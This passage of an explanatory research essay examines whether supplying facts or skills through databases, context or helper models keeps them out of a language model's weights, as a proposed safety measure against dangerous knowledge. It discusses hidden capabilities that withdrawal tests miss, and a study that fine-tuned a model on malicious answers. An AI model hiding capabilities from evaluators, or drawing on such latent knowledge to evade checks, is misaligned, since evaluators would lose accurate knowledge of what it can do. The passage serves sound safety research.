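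Results on other tests were mixed. Without the database, the web model did better than the Wikipedia model on T-REx and on PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things, but slightly worse on SimpleQA and FactScore. On TriviaQA, the ordinary model also gained much more from the web text than Co-LMLM did without its database, widening the gap between them from 1.5 points to 9.4. Broader text may have let more facts into the weights, but it didn't stop offloading from working.

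### A blocked model may know more than it shows

To run Co-LMLM without its database, Feldman and colleagues lowered the scores of the lookup markers so far that the model could no longer write them. This test may have understated how many facts the model's weights hold. In training, the model had learned to write a marker whenever a fact was due and to state the fact only after the lookup had closed, so blocking the marker made it state facts in a position where it had little training.

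A second version of the test would help. The experimenter could let the model make its lookup, return an empty or wrong value, and check whether the model still writes the right answer. A few worked examples of answering directly would also help, for the reasons given earlier. The paper doesn't describe either.

The LMLM researchers also fine-tuned models on questions about 200 invented authors. The loss on the values inside the lookups fell quickly in ordinary training and stayed high when they masked those values. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model trained with masking was never trained to write anything at that position. It could have learned a fact from the copy of the value repeated in the text and still have a high loss inside the lookup.

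They also deleted the database entries for 5% of the questions about these authors. The model's answers to those questions then became statistically indistinguishable from those of a comparable model that had never trained on them. This is a good result on an easy case, since no other text mentions the invented authors and the annotation covered them almost completely. The test also compares only outputs, and neither paper reports a relearning test, so the experiments can't show whether the deleted facts are absent from the weights or hidden in them.

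### Ordinary retrieval leaves the facts in the weights

Many AI products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages and puts them into the model's prompt. Developers usually add RAG after training, when the model has already learned what it could from its training text.

Feldman and colleagues gave their ordinary web-trained model four Wikipedia passages with each question. Its TriviaQA score rose from 18.6 to 42.5, which is better than Co-LMLM's 36.9 with its database. If the passages go away, the RAG model is back at 18.6, because its weights never changed, while Co-LMLM without its database drops to 9.2. RAG can therefore be the better way to answer questions, at least on this test, while doing nothing to keep the model ignorant. (On PopQA, Co-LMLM with its database beat the RAG model by 50.6 to 33.9.)

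Some systems also retrieve text during pretraining. The LMLM paper gives REALM and RETRO as examples. It says this approach reduces memorisation, but that both systems still store knowledge in their weights.

### When a model learns the rule instead of the facts

The LMLM experiments don't show when a model will learn to look facts up instead of memorising them. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) studies this question with invented biographies, starting from an argument about capacity.

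Suppose a model has *P* parameters of *b* bits each. There are then at most $2^{bP}$ different models of that kind. Suppose also that there are *N* people, and that each attribute *a*, such as birthplace, can take $|V_a|$ values. The number of possible sets of facts is $\left(\prod_a |V_a|\right)^N$. Each set needs a different model to answer every question about it correctly, so there must be at least as many models as sets. Taking logarithms gives

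$$P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|.$$

The number of parameters therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. In Houliston and colleagues' data, each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, so the four facts about each person come to about 31 bits. They cite measurements suggesting that language models store about 2 bits per parameter in practice. At that rate, each fact needs about 4 parameters, though their own models needed about 8.

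At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 382 million parameters can hold about 14 bits for each of the 54.6 million triples in the LMLM database. That is roughly enough to store one birth date per triple, and it leaves no capacity for grammar. An ordinary model of this size probably would not have memorised all the triples.

Capacity limits how much a model can memorise in total, but it doesn't stop the model from memorising any particular fact. The facts about a dangerous subject would take up very little of the capacity of today's large models. Someone who wants a model to lack those facts has to rely on the gradient argument.

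Houliston and colleagues proved that a small, fixed network is enough for a model that can query a database to answer questions about people's attributes. The network has to recognise which attribute a question is about, copy the person's name into a request, and copy the returned value into its answer. Its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them.

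The researchers tested this by training tiny models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, from random weights. Some had to answer directly, while others first queried a database and saw the value it returned. The model size needed for 95% accuracy kept growing with the number of facts when models answered directly, but levelled off at around 1,000 facts when they used a database.

The researchers then gave the models new databases about people they had never seen. Models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. They had memorised their training data, even though a database had supplied the answers during training. Models trained on more facts could look up facts about the new people, so they had learned the general rule for lookup.

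The number of repetitions probably explains the difference. Training ran for up to 100,000 steps of 128 examples each. With 1,000 facts, a model could see each one about 12,800 times, so memorising them was easy. With 100,000 facts, it would see each one only about 128 times, while the rule for making requests applied to every example. (The failing models might have memorised the names in the requests instead of the answers. The test on new databases can't distinguish the two.)

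For facts, whether looking them up is easier to learn than memorizing them depends on how many the database supplies and how often each one comes up in training. A database of only a few hundred dangerous facts might not keep them out of the weights if training repeated them often. It would be better to mix them with millions of harmless facts, as an LMLM's database does, so that looking things up becomes the easier habit to learn.

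Pretrained models quickly learn to use a database. When Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models and other existing language models, the models learned the format for requests in fewer than 20 steps, provided there were enough facts. Memorising the same facts took much longer, and the time increased with the number of facts.

Houliston and colleagues also made some facts predictable from others by giving people with the same family name the same birthplace, address and occupation. This reduced the number of parameters needed by models that answered directly, because they could learn one pattern per family instead of separate facts about each member. A model that has learned such a pattern can answer correctly about someone it has never read about. Masking one person's birthplace therefore does little to hide it if the model can infer it from relatives' birthplaces.

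### What a network does with the room it gains

If lookups free weights from storing facts, training can use those weights for something else. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a much larger scale. The researchers, from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, added a large lookup table called Engram to a language model.

At certain layers, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens of the text into row numbers, and the network fetches those rows of the table, each of which is a list of numbers. It then weights them according to the rest of the text. Gradient descent trains the table along with everything else, so this isn't offloading in the strict sense. The table's contents are still part of the model's parameters, and nobody can read or correct an entry as they could in an LMLM's database. But the design shows what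 the rest of the network does when it no longer has to recall common phrases and names.

The comparison was with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many blocks of weights (the experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. Both models had 27 billion parameters and needed the same computation per token. The model with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, as one might expect. Its lead was larger on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, at 5.0 points. It was also better at mathematics and programming, and it scored 97.0 at finding several items in a long text, compared with 84.2 for the mixture-of-experts model.

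Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the network. An ordinary model uses its first few layers to piece together names and set phrases that span several tokens. When the table does this instead, those layers can start on harder work, as if the network were deeper. The table also handles relationships between neighbouring words, which frees the attention mechanism for more distant parts of the text.

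The LMLMs didn't show a similar benefit. On five tests of language understanding, the 382-million-parameter LMLM averaged 37.8 and the ordinary model 37.7. Random guessing would give 30.7, so these models may have been too small for the tests to detect a difference.

Better reasoning could undermine offloading as a safety measure. It would let a model infer more of the facts its developers kept out of its weights, much as the small models could infer a birthplace from a family name.

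Lookup can take over only part of a network's work. Cheng and colleagues varied how the parameters not used on a given token were split between the lookup table and the experts. Smaller test models predicted text best with 20% to 25% of those parameters in the table. At about 60% they did no better than with no table, and above that they did worse, because too few experts were left for the computation that depends on context.

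## If the answer is always in the context, do the weights still learn it?

The database experiments leave some doubt about how much supplying an answer keeps the weights from learning it. Researchers who study in-context learning, where a model works out an answer from the current input without any change to its weights, can test this more directly. They train small networks on artificial tasks in which the context supplies the answer, then check whether the weights have learned it too.

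### Telling the two kinds of learning apart

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, used a typical task. Their data contained 12,800 handwritten characters, each with its own label and 20 drawings. A training example showed the network two labelled drawings and then a third, the query, whose label it had to predict. One of the two labelled drawings always showed the same character as the query, so the network could match the drawings and copy the label. The labels also stayed the same throughout training, so the network could memorise each character's label instead.

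The resource in this task covers every case and is always correct, so if a supplied answer can keep anything out of the weights, it should do so here. Singh and colleagues used four tests to find out which method the network had learned.

| Test | What the context shows | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | The query's character, with an arbitrary label | Whether the network can read the answer from the context |
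| No label | Neither the query's character nor its label | Whether it can recall the label from its weights |
| Loose label | The right label, next to the wrong character | Whether it can recognise the right label when it sees it |
| Swapped labels | Both characters, with their labels exchanged | Which method wins when the two disagree |

The "no label" test is a withdrawal test. The "loose label" test can detect knowledge that a withdrawal test would miss, and this difference turned out to matter.

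### When the context works, the weights change less

Results in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) support the argument for offloading. The researchers first trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on 12,000 short tasks, each with its own labelled examples in the context. The networks learned to solve new tasks from the examples alone. The researchers then trained the networks further on one new task at a time, with the examples still in the context, and tracked their errors.

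In one task, the network sorted items into two categories. Each item had two features, comparable to the length and angle of a line. When one feature alone decided the category, the network got nearly everything right from the start, so the loss was low and the weights changed little. When the category depended on both features, the network made many more errors, which changed the weights. An earlier version of the paper, *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024), reports that before the further training, with the examples grouped by category, accuracy on new items was 99.1% for the one-feature task and 70.9% for the two-feature task.

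Every question in the further training was about one of the examples in the context. The answer was therefore available in both versions, but the network couldn't use it reliably in the harder one. A supplied answer reduces the pressure on the weights only to the extent that the network can use it.

Russin and colleagues also ran what was in effect a withdrawal test, on a task that paired coloured animals with positions on a grid. During the further training, they randomly stopped the network from attending to some of the examples in its context. The more often they did this, the more errors the network made in training, and the better it later answered with no examples in the context. This fits the "explaining away" account that Bhalla and colleagues gave of post-training, in which the weights learn what nothing else accounts for. But the network may have improved partly because blocking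 much of its context gave it more practice at answering without it.

People show a similar trade-off. Russin and colleagues cite experiments in which volunteers learned by trial and error which response went with each stimulus. When there were few enough stimuli to hold in working memory, the volunteers learned the responses within a few presentations, and brain recordings showed weaker error signals. With more stimuli, they learned more slowly but remembered the responses better later. Frank's explanation, given in Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), is that errors prompt the brain to update long-term memory, while error-free actions learned in context don't engage it in the same way. The parallel illustrates the idea, but it is weak evidence about how language models learn.

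### The weights can take over later

Singh and colleagues found that the effect may not last. They trained a two-layer transformer from random weights on the handwritten characters, and it first learned to use the context. After about 3 million training examples, it also began to use associations stored in its weights, and by about 20 million it mainly relied on them. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network gave the label it had learned in training instead of the one next to the matching drawing. This fading is called the transience of in-context learning.

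There were 12,800 characters, so each had been the query about 230 times after 3 million examples and about 1,600 times after 20 million. The context had contained the right answer every time.

In the "loose label" test, the network picked the right one of the two labels in the context 98.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But in the "no label" test, it named the right label only 0.08% of the time, even after much longer training. This is ten times better than guessing among 12,800 labels, but useless in practice. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid "context-constrained in-weights learning". The right label must appear somewhere in the context, but the network uses its weights to recognise it.

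A rough calculation shows how the two scores are compatible. Suppose the network had narrowed each character's label down to about 330 of the 12,800. The wrong label in the context would be among those 330 only 2.6% of the time. The network would then have to guess between the two labels, so it would choose wrongly 1.3% of the time. Without the right label in the context, it would have to guess among all 330 and would be right 0.3% of the time. The real score was even lower, probably because this network answers by copying labels from the context, and the right one wasn't there to copy.

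The weights therefore held a good deal of knowledge that an ordinary withdrawal test would have missed almost entirely. Such knowledge would be a hidden capability in a model that someone was trying to keep ignorant of a dangerous subject, because a user who could list some plausible answers might get the model to pick out the right one.

### What "strategy coopetition" means

Singh and colleagues looked inside the network to explain the change. In the early method, first-layer attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, copy information about each drawing onto the label next to it. Second-layer heads then find the label whose drawing matches the query and copy that label to the output. In the later method, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the neighbouring drawing. The second layer works much as before, but it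 matches the query directly to a label.

The researchers checked this by combining weights from different stages of training. When they gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training, the shift from context to weights looked almost the same. When they held the first layer at a given stage, the shift stopped at that stage.

"Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between rivals. The two methods compete for the first layer but share the second, so learning one can help with the other. The researchers showed this by reassigning the labels in every example, which left nothing to memorise. The network then struggled to learn to use the context, although no other method could work. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had come to rely on its weights. Having something to memorise had apparently helped the original network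 learn to use the context.

The help depends on timing. The researchers also trained networks on data that required the memorising method, then switched them to the original task. Networks that had already learned that method well never began to use the context. A resource introduced late may therefore not even change how the model behaves, which is another reason to supply it from the start.

Singh and colleagues summarise the race between the two methods in a small mathematical model. In simplified notation, its loss is

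$$L = (L_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,L_{\text{weights}} + \alpha\,\lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2.$$

$L_{\text{context}}$ and $L_{\text{weights}}$ are the errors of the two methods. The model multiplies them, so the loss is low if either method works. The vectors *a* and *d* represent what the first layer contributes to each method, and the last term raises the loss when the network keeps both. The number *μ* sets how much worse the context method is in the long run, even when the network has learned it perfectly.

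In this model, the first term pushes the network to learn the memorising method in proportion to $L_{\text{context}} + \mu$. Learning to use the context can only reduce that factor to *μ*. In simulations with *μ* = 0.1, the network learned the context method first, because *a* had 20 entries to learn and *d* had 160, but the memorising method eventually replaced it. With *μ* = 0, the context method also came first, but the memorising method never replaced it.

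In the original task, the network has to recognise that two different drawings show the same character, which is a likely source of lasting error. In an experiment based on the model, Singh and colleagues made the drawing in the context identical to the query. The network then kept using the context for as long as they trained it, and so did a 12-layer transformer.

This result is encouraging for offloading, at least with resources whose answers need only copying. A calculator's reply contains the exact digits the model must write. Co-LMLM's reworded facts are more like the different drawings, so they may leave more pressure to memorise. The experiment may also help explain why Russin and colleagues found so little learning in the weights when the model could answer from the context, since their training questions repeated an item from the context exactly.

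### What decides when the weights take over

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on the network's circuits. Their theoretical model has one part that memorises, one part that uses the context, and a gate that learns which of them has the lower error on each input. After an item has come up *N* times, the memorising part's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by roughly

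$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N},$$

where *C* is the number of possible labels. With ten labels, the excess is about 0.21 after 100 appearances and 0.03 after 1,000.

The loss from using the context has a floor, which rises with the number of irrelevant examples mixed in with the useful ones. Under the settings that Chan and colleagues use to illustrate their formulas, with one irrelevant example among eight, the formulas imply that memorising overtakes using the context once an item has appeared somewhere between about 200 and 2,000 times.

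In this account, the outcome depends on how often each item comes up. Chan and colleagues tested this on handwritten characters, 20 common and 1,603 rare. The network never learned to use the context for the common characters. It did so for the rare ones at first, then gradually stopped. A rare character came up about 200 times in 100,000 training steps, while a common one came up that often in about 200 steps.

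The number of different items matters for the same reason. When Singh and colleagues cut their data to 1,600 characters with five drawings of each, the network memorised so quickly that it never learned to use the context. Houliston and colleagues' models also failed to learn a general lookup rule when the database was small.

Chan and colleagues varied the share of training examples with a relevant context from 10% to 99%. Networks used the context more as that share rose, but with enough data they could still come to rely on memorisation instead. Even when the context always contained the answer, networks learned to memorise if it also contained several irrelevant examples. A search engine that returns one useful page among many would therefore probably prevent less memorisation than a calculator would.

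Chan and colleagues also made memorisation harder by adding noise to the inputs of an artificial task. With enough noise, the networks kept relying on the context however large the training set was. But their theory doesn't explain why, with very noisy drawings of characters, the network stopped using the context even though memorising never became more accurate than using it.

Penalising large weights also affects the outcome. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Singh and others in which such a penalty made the use of context last longer and the memorised knowledge fade instead. This would favour offloading if it carried over to large models.

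Anand and colleagues tried a more forceful method on small models. They repeatedly reset the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, so that the models couldn't rely on anything stored there. The models kept using the context for both common and rare words. When the researchers reset the embeddings for only part of training, the models used their weights for common words and the context for rare ones. The method targets knowledge stored in the embeddings, so it may not work for knowledge stored deeper in a network.

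### How far this applies to language models

There is some evidence from models trained on ordinary text that the weights still learn what the context provides. Anand and colleagues examined versions of BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words, saved at different stages of training on Wikipedia and books. They tested how well its internal states distinguished nouns from adjectives, which a model can work out from the sentence or memorise for each word. As training went on, the embeddings alone came to distinguish them almost as well as the states that also reflected the rest of the sentence. The advantage of context disappeared sooner for common words. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", the model came to classify words by their usual role instead of their position.

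The weights had therefore stored something that the context often supplied. But this is a less direct test than the artificial tasks, because a sentence doesn't always show a word's part of speech, and the training text gave the model many other reasons to learn it.

Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. They then put a false answer in the prompt, for example that Kaitlyn lives in "Kjheergg". The original model always repeated the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the city it had memorised. So memorised answers can override supplied ones in a real language model. The prompts used in fine-tuning didn't include the answers, so the experiment can't show whether including them would have prevented the memorising.

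On this evidence, if using a supplied answer leaves almost no error, it can keep an association out of the weights even in the longest training runs so far. Otherwise it mostly delays the learning, and how long depends on how often the item comes up. A very famous person's birthday would probably come up often enough for the weights to learn it.

The figures of a few hundred or a few thousand appearances come from tiny networks and shouldn't be applied directly to large ones. The use of context faded much more slowly in Singh and colleagues' 12-layer transformer, and the fading was still incomplete when training ended. Their two-layer network also lacked the feed-forward layers in which language models seem to store many facts. Adding these layers increased outright memorisation when there were few characters and few drawings of each. In another setting, the use of context faded and then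 returned, so the researchers didn't draw conclusions about where such networks end up.

Transience also does not mean that large models lose the general ability to learn from context. Russin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 nine examples from the task with the coloured animals, and both models could work out the positions of animals they had not seen. In the small experiments, the use of context fades for items that a network has seen many times, but language models constantly encounter new names and combinations for which the weights hold no answer.

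The tasks also consist of arbitrary associations, such as a character and its label, which a network can learn only from the examples. None of these experiments tested whether supplying the answer can delay learning a general method, such as multiplication, that applies to many different examples.

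## Can a network still represent something its outputs no longer need?

Research on dataset shortcuts comes closer to testing a general method. A model judging whether one sentence implies a second can do fairly well by checking whether every word of the second appears in the first. Unlike the label of a handwritten character, this check works on examples the model has never seen. The product of experts described earlier offloads such a shortcut to a small helper model, so the main model should not need to learn it.

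### The answers change

The main model's answers do depend less on the shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, alongside a helper that saw only the claim. They then tested it on FEVER-Symmetric, where the claim's wording alone doesn't predict the answer. Accuracy was 56.5% after ordinary training and 66.3% with the product of experts.

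Another test, HANS, consists of sentence pairs that share their words but may differ in meaning. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". The product of experts gained 4.4 points here, and a second method, debiased focal loss, gained 7.4. The second method keeps the two models' predictions separate and multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

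$$\big(1 - p_B(y)\big)^\gamma,$$

where $p_B(y)$ is the helper's probability for the right answer and *γ* sets the strength of the effect. With *γ* = 2, the researchers' default, an example that the helper gets right with probability 0.9 counts for only a hundredth of its usual loss. This is a graded version of loss masking.

The helper protected the main model only against the shortcut it supplied. When the helper saw only the second sentence, the main model scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below the 61.9% it reached after ordinary training.

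### The shortcut becomes easier to read

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested whether the shortcut had also disappeared from inside the network. They fine-tuned BERT with and without helpers, five times each from different random seeds. They trained a linear probe to tell, from the network's internal summary of a sentence pair, whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't do much computation of its own.

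Accuracy can be a misleading measure, because a probe may simply memorise its training examples. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how easily the probe learned. Suppose someone has the network's summary of every pair and needs to be told which pairs overlap. Half of them do, so without a probe the message takes one bit per pair. A probe that gives the right answer probability *p* reduces this to $-\log_2 p$ bits. The probe trains on a first batch of pairs and predicts the next, then trains on both and predicts a third, and so on through the data. The compression is

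$$C = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}}}{L_{\text{online}}},$$

the length of the message without the probe divided by its length with it. A probe that learns from few examples saves more bits, so high compression means that the information is easy to read.

The last column of the table gives the model's own accuracy on HANS pairs in which the two sentences share their words but the second does not follow from the first.

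| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy on misleading pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts, helper trained alongside | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| Debiased focal loss, small BERT as helper | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Word overlap became easier to read from the network as the model's answers depended on it less. The message took 0.31 bits per pair with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.25 with the product of experts.

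It is less clear how general this increase is. On SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, the same product of experts raised compression only from 4.6 to 4.9, and for negative words in FEVER claims, only from 2.97 to 3.00. Both differences are within the variation between runs. Two other methods lowered compression for word overlap on SNLI while improving the answers. Better answers correlated with higher compression in six of seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, but each correlation is based on only six to eight models.

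The main result held up in a near-replication. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured a compression of 3.29 after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.68 with a product of experts. The evidence that helpers make a shortcut easier to read is therefore decent but uneven. They rarely make it harder to read, and that is enough to count against offloading.

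### Was it there before fine-tuning?

One explanation is that BERT had already learned to detect overlap in pretraining, before any helper was involved. Pretraining can leave a lot of information for a probe to find. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained older kinds of networks on sentence pairs and probed them for the tense of the main verb. For one network, the probe was right 82% of the time with pretrained word embeddings as the starting point and 61% with random ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

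But pretraining accounts for only part of Mendelson and Belinkov's result. Ordinary fine-tuning raised compression for word overlap from 1.9 in the pretrained network to 3.2. It made most of the other linguistic properties they probed, such as tense and sentence length, harder to read, and adding a helper had very little effect on those. Training seems to have strengthened the word-overlap shortcut in particular.

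Pretrained BERT may still have detected repeated words well and kept that information in its representations of the individual words. Fine-tuning might then have done little more than move it into the summary of the pair, the only place Mendelson and Belinkov probed.

### Correcting for a shortcut requires detecting it

A second explanation is that the main model has to detect the shortcut to make up for the helper's mistakes. Lyu and colleagues argue similarly that such methods change the probability the model assigns to each label given the shortcut, but leave the shortcut in the representation.

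The formula for the product of experts shows why this could happen. If $p^*(k)$ is the true probability of label *k*, the combined prediction is right when the main model's own prediction satisfies

$$\ln p_M(k) = \ln p^*(k) - \ln p_B(k) + c,$$

where *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The helper's prediction appears with a minus sign. It cancels out if the shortcut and the rest of the sentence pair are separate pieces of evidence about the label, but otherwise the main model's best answer depends on the shortcut too.

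Suppose the helper gives "follows" a probability of 0.9 when the words overlap and 0.1 when they don't. Take a pair where the second sentence does not follow, and suppose the combined model should give odds of 99 to 1 against "follows". If the words don't overlap, the helper already gives odds of 9 to 1 against, so the main model needs to contribute only 11 to 1. If they do overlap, the helper gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor, so the main model needs to contribute 891 to 1 against. A main model that can detect overlap can therefore give the stronger odds when the helper is wrong.

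Debiased focal loss can go further and reverse the shortcut. Suppose that out of 100 pairs with overlapping words, the second sentence follows in 90, and the helper again assigns that outcome a probability of 0.9. With *γ* = 2, those 90 pairs have a combined weight of 0.9, and the other 10 have a combined weight of 8.1. Overlap is now a fairly reliable sign that the second sentence does *not* follow. With *γ* = 1 the two groups have equal weight, and higher values make the reversed shortcut stronger. This fits another of Mendelson and Belinkov's results, that word overlap became easier to read as they raised *γ* from 1 to 4.

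If this explanation is right, a model with a calculator has very little to correct, because its helper is hardly ever wrong.

The main model can also work without the extra information. To make the shortcut harder to read, Lyu and colleagues had to train against it directly, adding a loss term that pushes apart the representations of pairs that look alike to the helper but have different labels. Compression fell to 2.79, below the value for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on HANS was 68.3%, compared with 67.3% for their product of experts.

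A similar overcorrection occurs in larger models. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on malicious answers while supplying the malice through either a prompt or a vector added to the model's internal state. After they removed the prompt or vector, the model scored 31.5 out of 100 for malice if it had been trained with the prompt and 37.5 if trained with the vector, compared with 91.9 if trained with neither.

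The prompt brought the gradient along the malice direction close to zero, much as the offloading argument predicts. The vector reversed the gradient, so training pushed the model away from malice. On a model that was already malicious, training with the vector ended 61 points lower than training without it, while the prompt made almost no difference. But when Grant and colleagues removed the part of the gradient along the malice direction, the prompt still protected the model and the vector protected it less well. Pressure along that direction therefore explains only part of the effect.

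### Information present and information used

The third explanation is that the probe finds information the model isn't using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that later layers may never use what a probe can decode. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a probe that recovered the right answer in 74% of cases where the model answered incorrectly.

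Training does not reliably remove information that a task doesn't need. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help with the task, and could read tense from them about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. They also put the letter "c" into a random half of the strings in an artificial task, where it was irrelevant, and a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that training image classifiers made irrelevant features harder to read than in an untrained network, but didn't remove them.

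To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, an experimenter has to change that information and see whether the model's answer changes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this by rewriting sentences to remove a suspected shortcut while keeping the meaning. They tested ten shortcuts that predicted labels in the training data. BERT relied on nine, and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same sentence pairs, relied on six. A shortcut can therefore predict labels in the training data without the model depending on it.

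The change can also be made inside the network. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied saved versions of the Pythia language models, which have from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, a probe could already read the relevant variable almost perfectly at every size. Xun then pushed the model's internal state in the direction the probe had found. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, this affected the answers no more than random pushes of the same size. (The push was at a single layer and in a single direction, so the models may have used the same information in some other form.)

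Information a network doesn't use can still matter, because someone may later use it. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa to guess people's occupations from their biographies. The model recognised women more reliably in occupations with many women, with a correlation of 0.76. Training on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation lowered the correlation to 0.32. The researchers then retrained only the final layer on the original biographies, keeping the rest of the network frozen, and the correlation rose to 0.70. This works like a relearning test that needs very little training, and it shows that the balanced data had mostly changed how the last layer used gender.

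When Orgad and colleagues instead deleted names and gendered words from the training text, gender became much harder to read from the network, with compression falling from 4.12 to 1.70, but the correlation fell only to 0.70. So a model can stop using information it still holds, and it can also lose much of that information while its answers hardly improve on this measure.

None of the 2026 studies repeats Mendelson and Belinkov's experiment on a large language model. The closest in method, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), reports that a 14-million-parameter model agreed with its helper 45% of the time instead of 50%. But Mathew measured only the model's answers, and the method gives less weight to examples where the helper is confident instead of multiplying the two predictions. The evidence that a supplied shortcut stays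 readable therefore still comes only from models of about BERT's size.

### From a feature of the input to a skill

Detecting word overlap takes little more than matching words in the input, and even a network with random weights represents it to some extent. The real task also requires comparing the two sentences, so tracking shared words was useful to the main model whatever the helper did. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected this, noting that the features a helper relies on can include information the task needs.

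Multiplication takes many more steps, and a network is very unlikely to carry out all of them by accident. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that a model given a calculator from the start would learn to multiply anyway. They are more worrying for skills whose parts are useful elsewhere. Planning a cyberattack, for example, draws on knowledge of networks and programming that ordinary technical work also requires. A resource that supplied finished plans might keep a model from learning to combine that knowledge into a plan, but the model would still have the knowledge.

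A probe for a skill should look for the skill's result. In the model with the calculator, an experimenter could try to read the digits of the product from the network's internal state just before the calculator returns its answer. A linear probe can't do long multiplication, so if it could read every digit for numbers outside its training data, the network must have done the multiplication itself. If the probe failed, the network might still have the skill, because a model that can multiply may not do so when a calculator is about to supply the answer.

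## How could broad pretraining teach the skill anyway?

Developers can attach a calculator to every arithmetic exercise they write, but not to every sentence on the web that involves a sum. Calculating helps a model predict parts of this text, such as the £540 total on an invoice for 12 chairs at £45 each, or someone's age at death in a biography that has already given the years of their birth and death. It also helps when a program averages a list and shows the output in a comment, or when a proof multiplies out two brackets.

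Broad pretraining could teach a model arithmetic in three ways. Many passages require a calculation where no calculator is available. The model can also learn parts of arithmetic, such as copying digits and tracking their positions, from tasks that contain no sums. Finally, it may infer a rule from scattered examples even if no document states it.

### Passages without a calculator

It would be natural to expect that covering 90% of multiplications with a calculator removes most of the ability to multiply. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. As an illustration, not a measurement, suppose that a model's error at multiplication falls as the number of unaided examples, *n*, to the power −0.3. If the calculator covers a share *c* of the examples, (1 − *c*)*n* of them are left, and the error grows by a factor of

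$$\frac{\big((1-c)\,n\big)^{-0.3}}{n^{-0.3}} = (1-c)^{-0.3}.$$

For a training text with 10 million multiplications, this gives:

| Coverage | Unaided examples left | Error compared with no calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000,000 | 1 |
| 90% | 1,000,000 | 2.0 times |
| 99% | 100,000 | 4.0 times |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 7.9 times |

To make the error ten times as large, developers would have to cover about 99.95% of the examples.

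The exponent is close to one that researchers have measured for language models as a whole. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote a formula for the loss of the Chinchilla models, with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text:

$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The 1.61 is loss that no model could remove, because a writer could have continued the text in several ways.

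Single abilities may behave quite differently from the average. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, fitted the same kind of formula to nine question-answering tests. The exponent for training text ranged from 0.09 on CommonsenseQA to 0.96 on SimpleQA. If these exponents applied to unaided examples, covering 99% of examples would raise the error by about half on CommonsenseQA and multiply it by about 80 on SimpleQA. The other results don't show a consistent difference between general knowledge and obscure facts. Natural Questions, which also asks for facts, had an exponent of 0.35, lower than the 0.47 for HellaSwag, a common-sense test. The exponent for SimpleQA also dropped to 0.53 in a second fit.

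A developer could try to raise coverage by searching the training text for sums. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give reason to think that this would miss much of what teaches the skill. They took 5 million documents from the pretraining text of two Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and estimated how much each document had influenced the models' answers to 80 questions. Half of the questions asked for facts. The others required two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution of an equation. The estimate for a document *x* is

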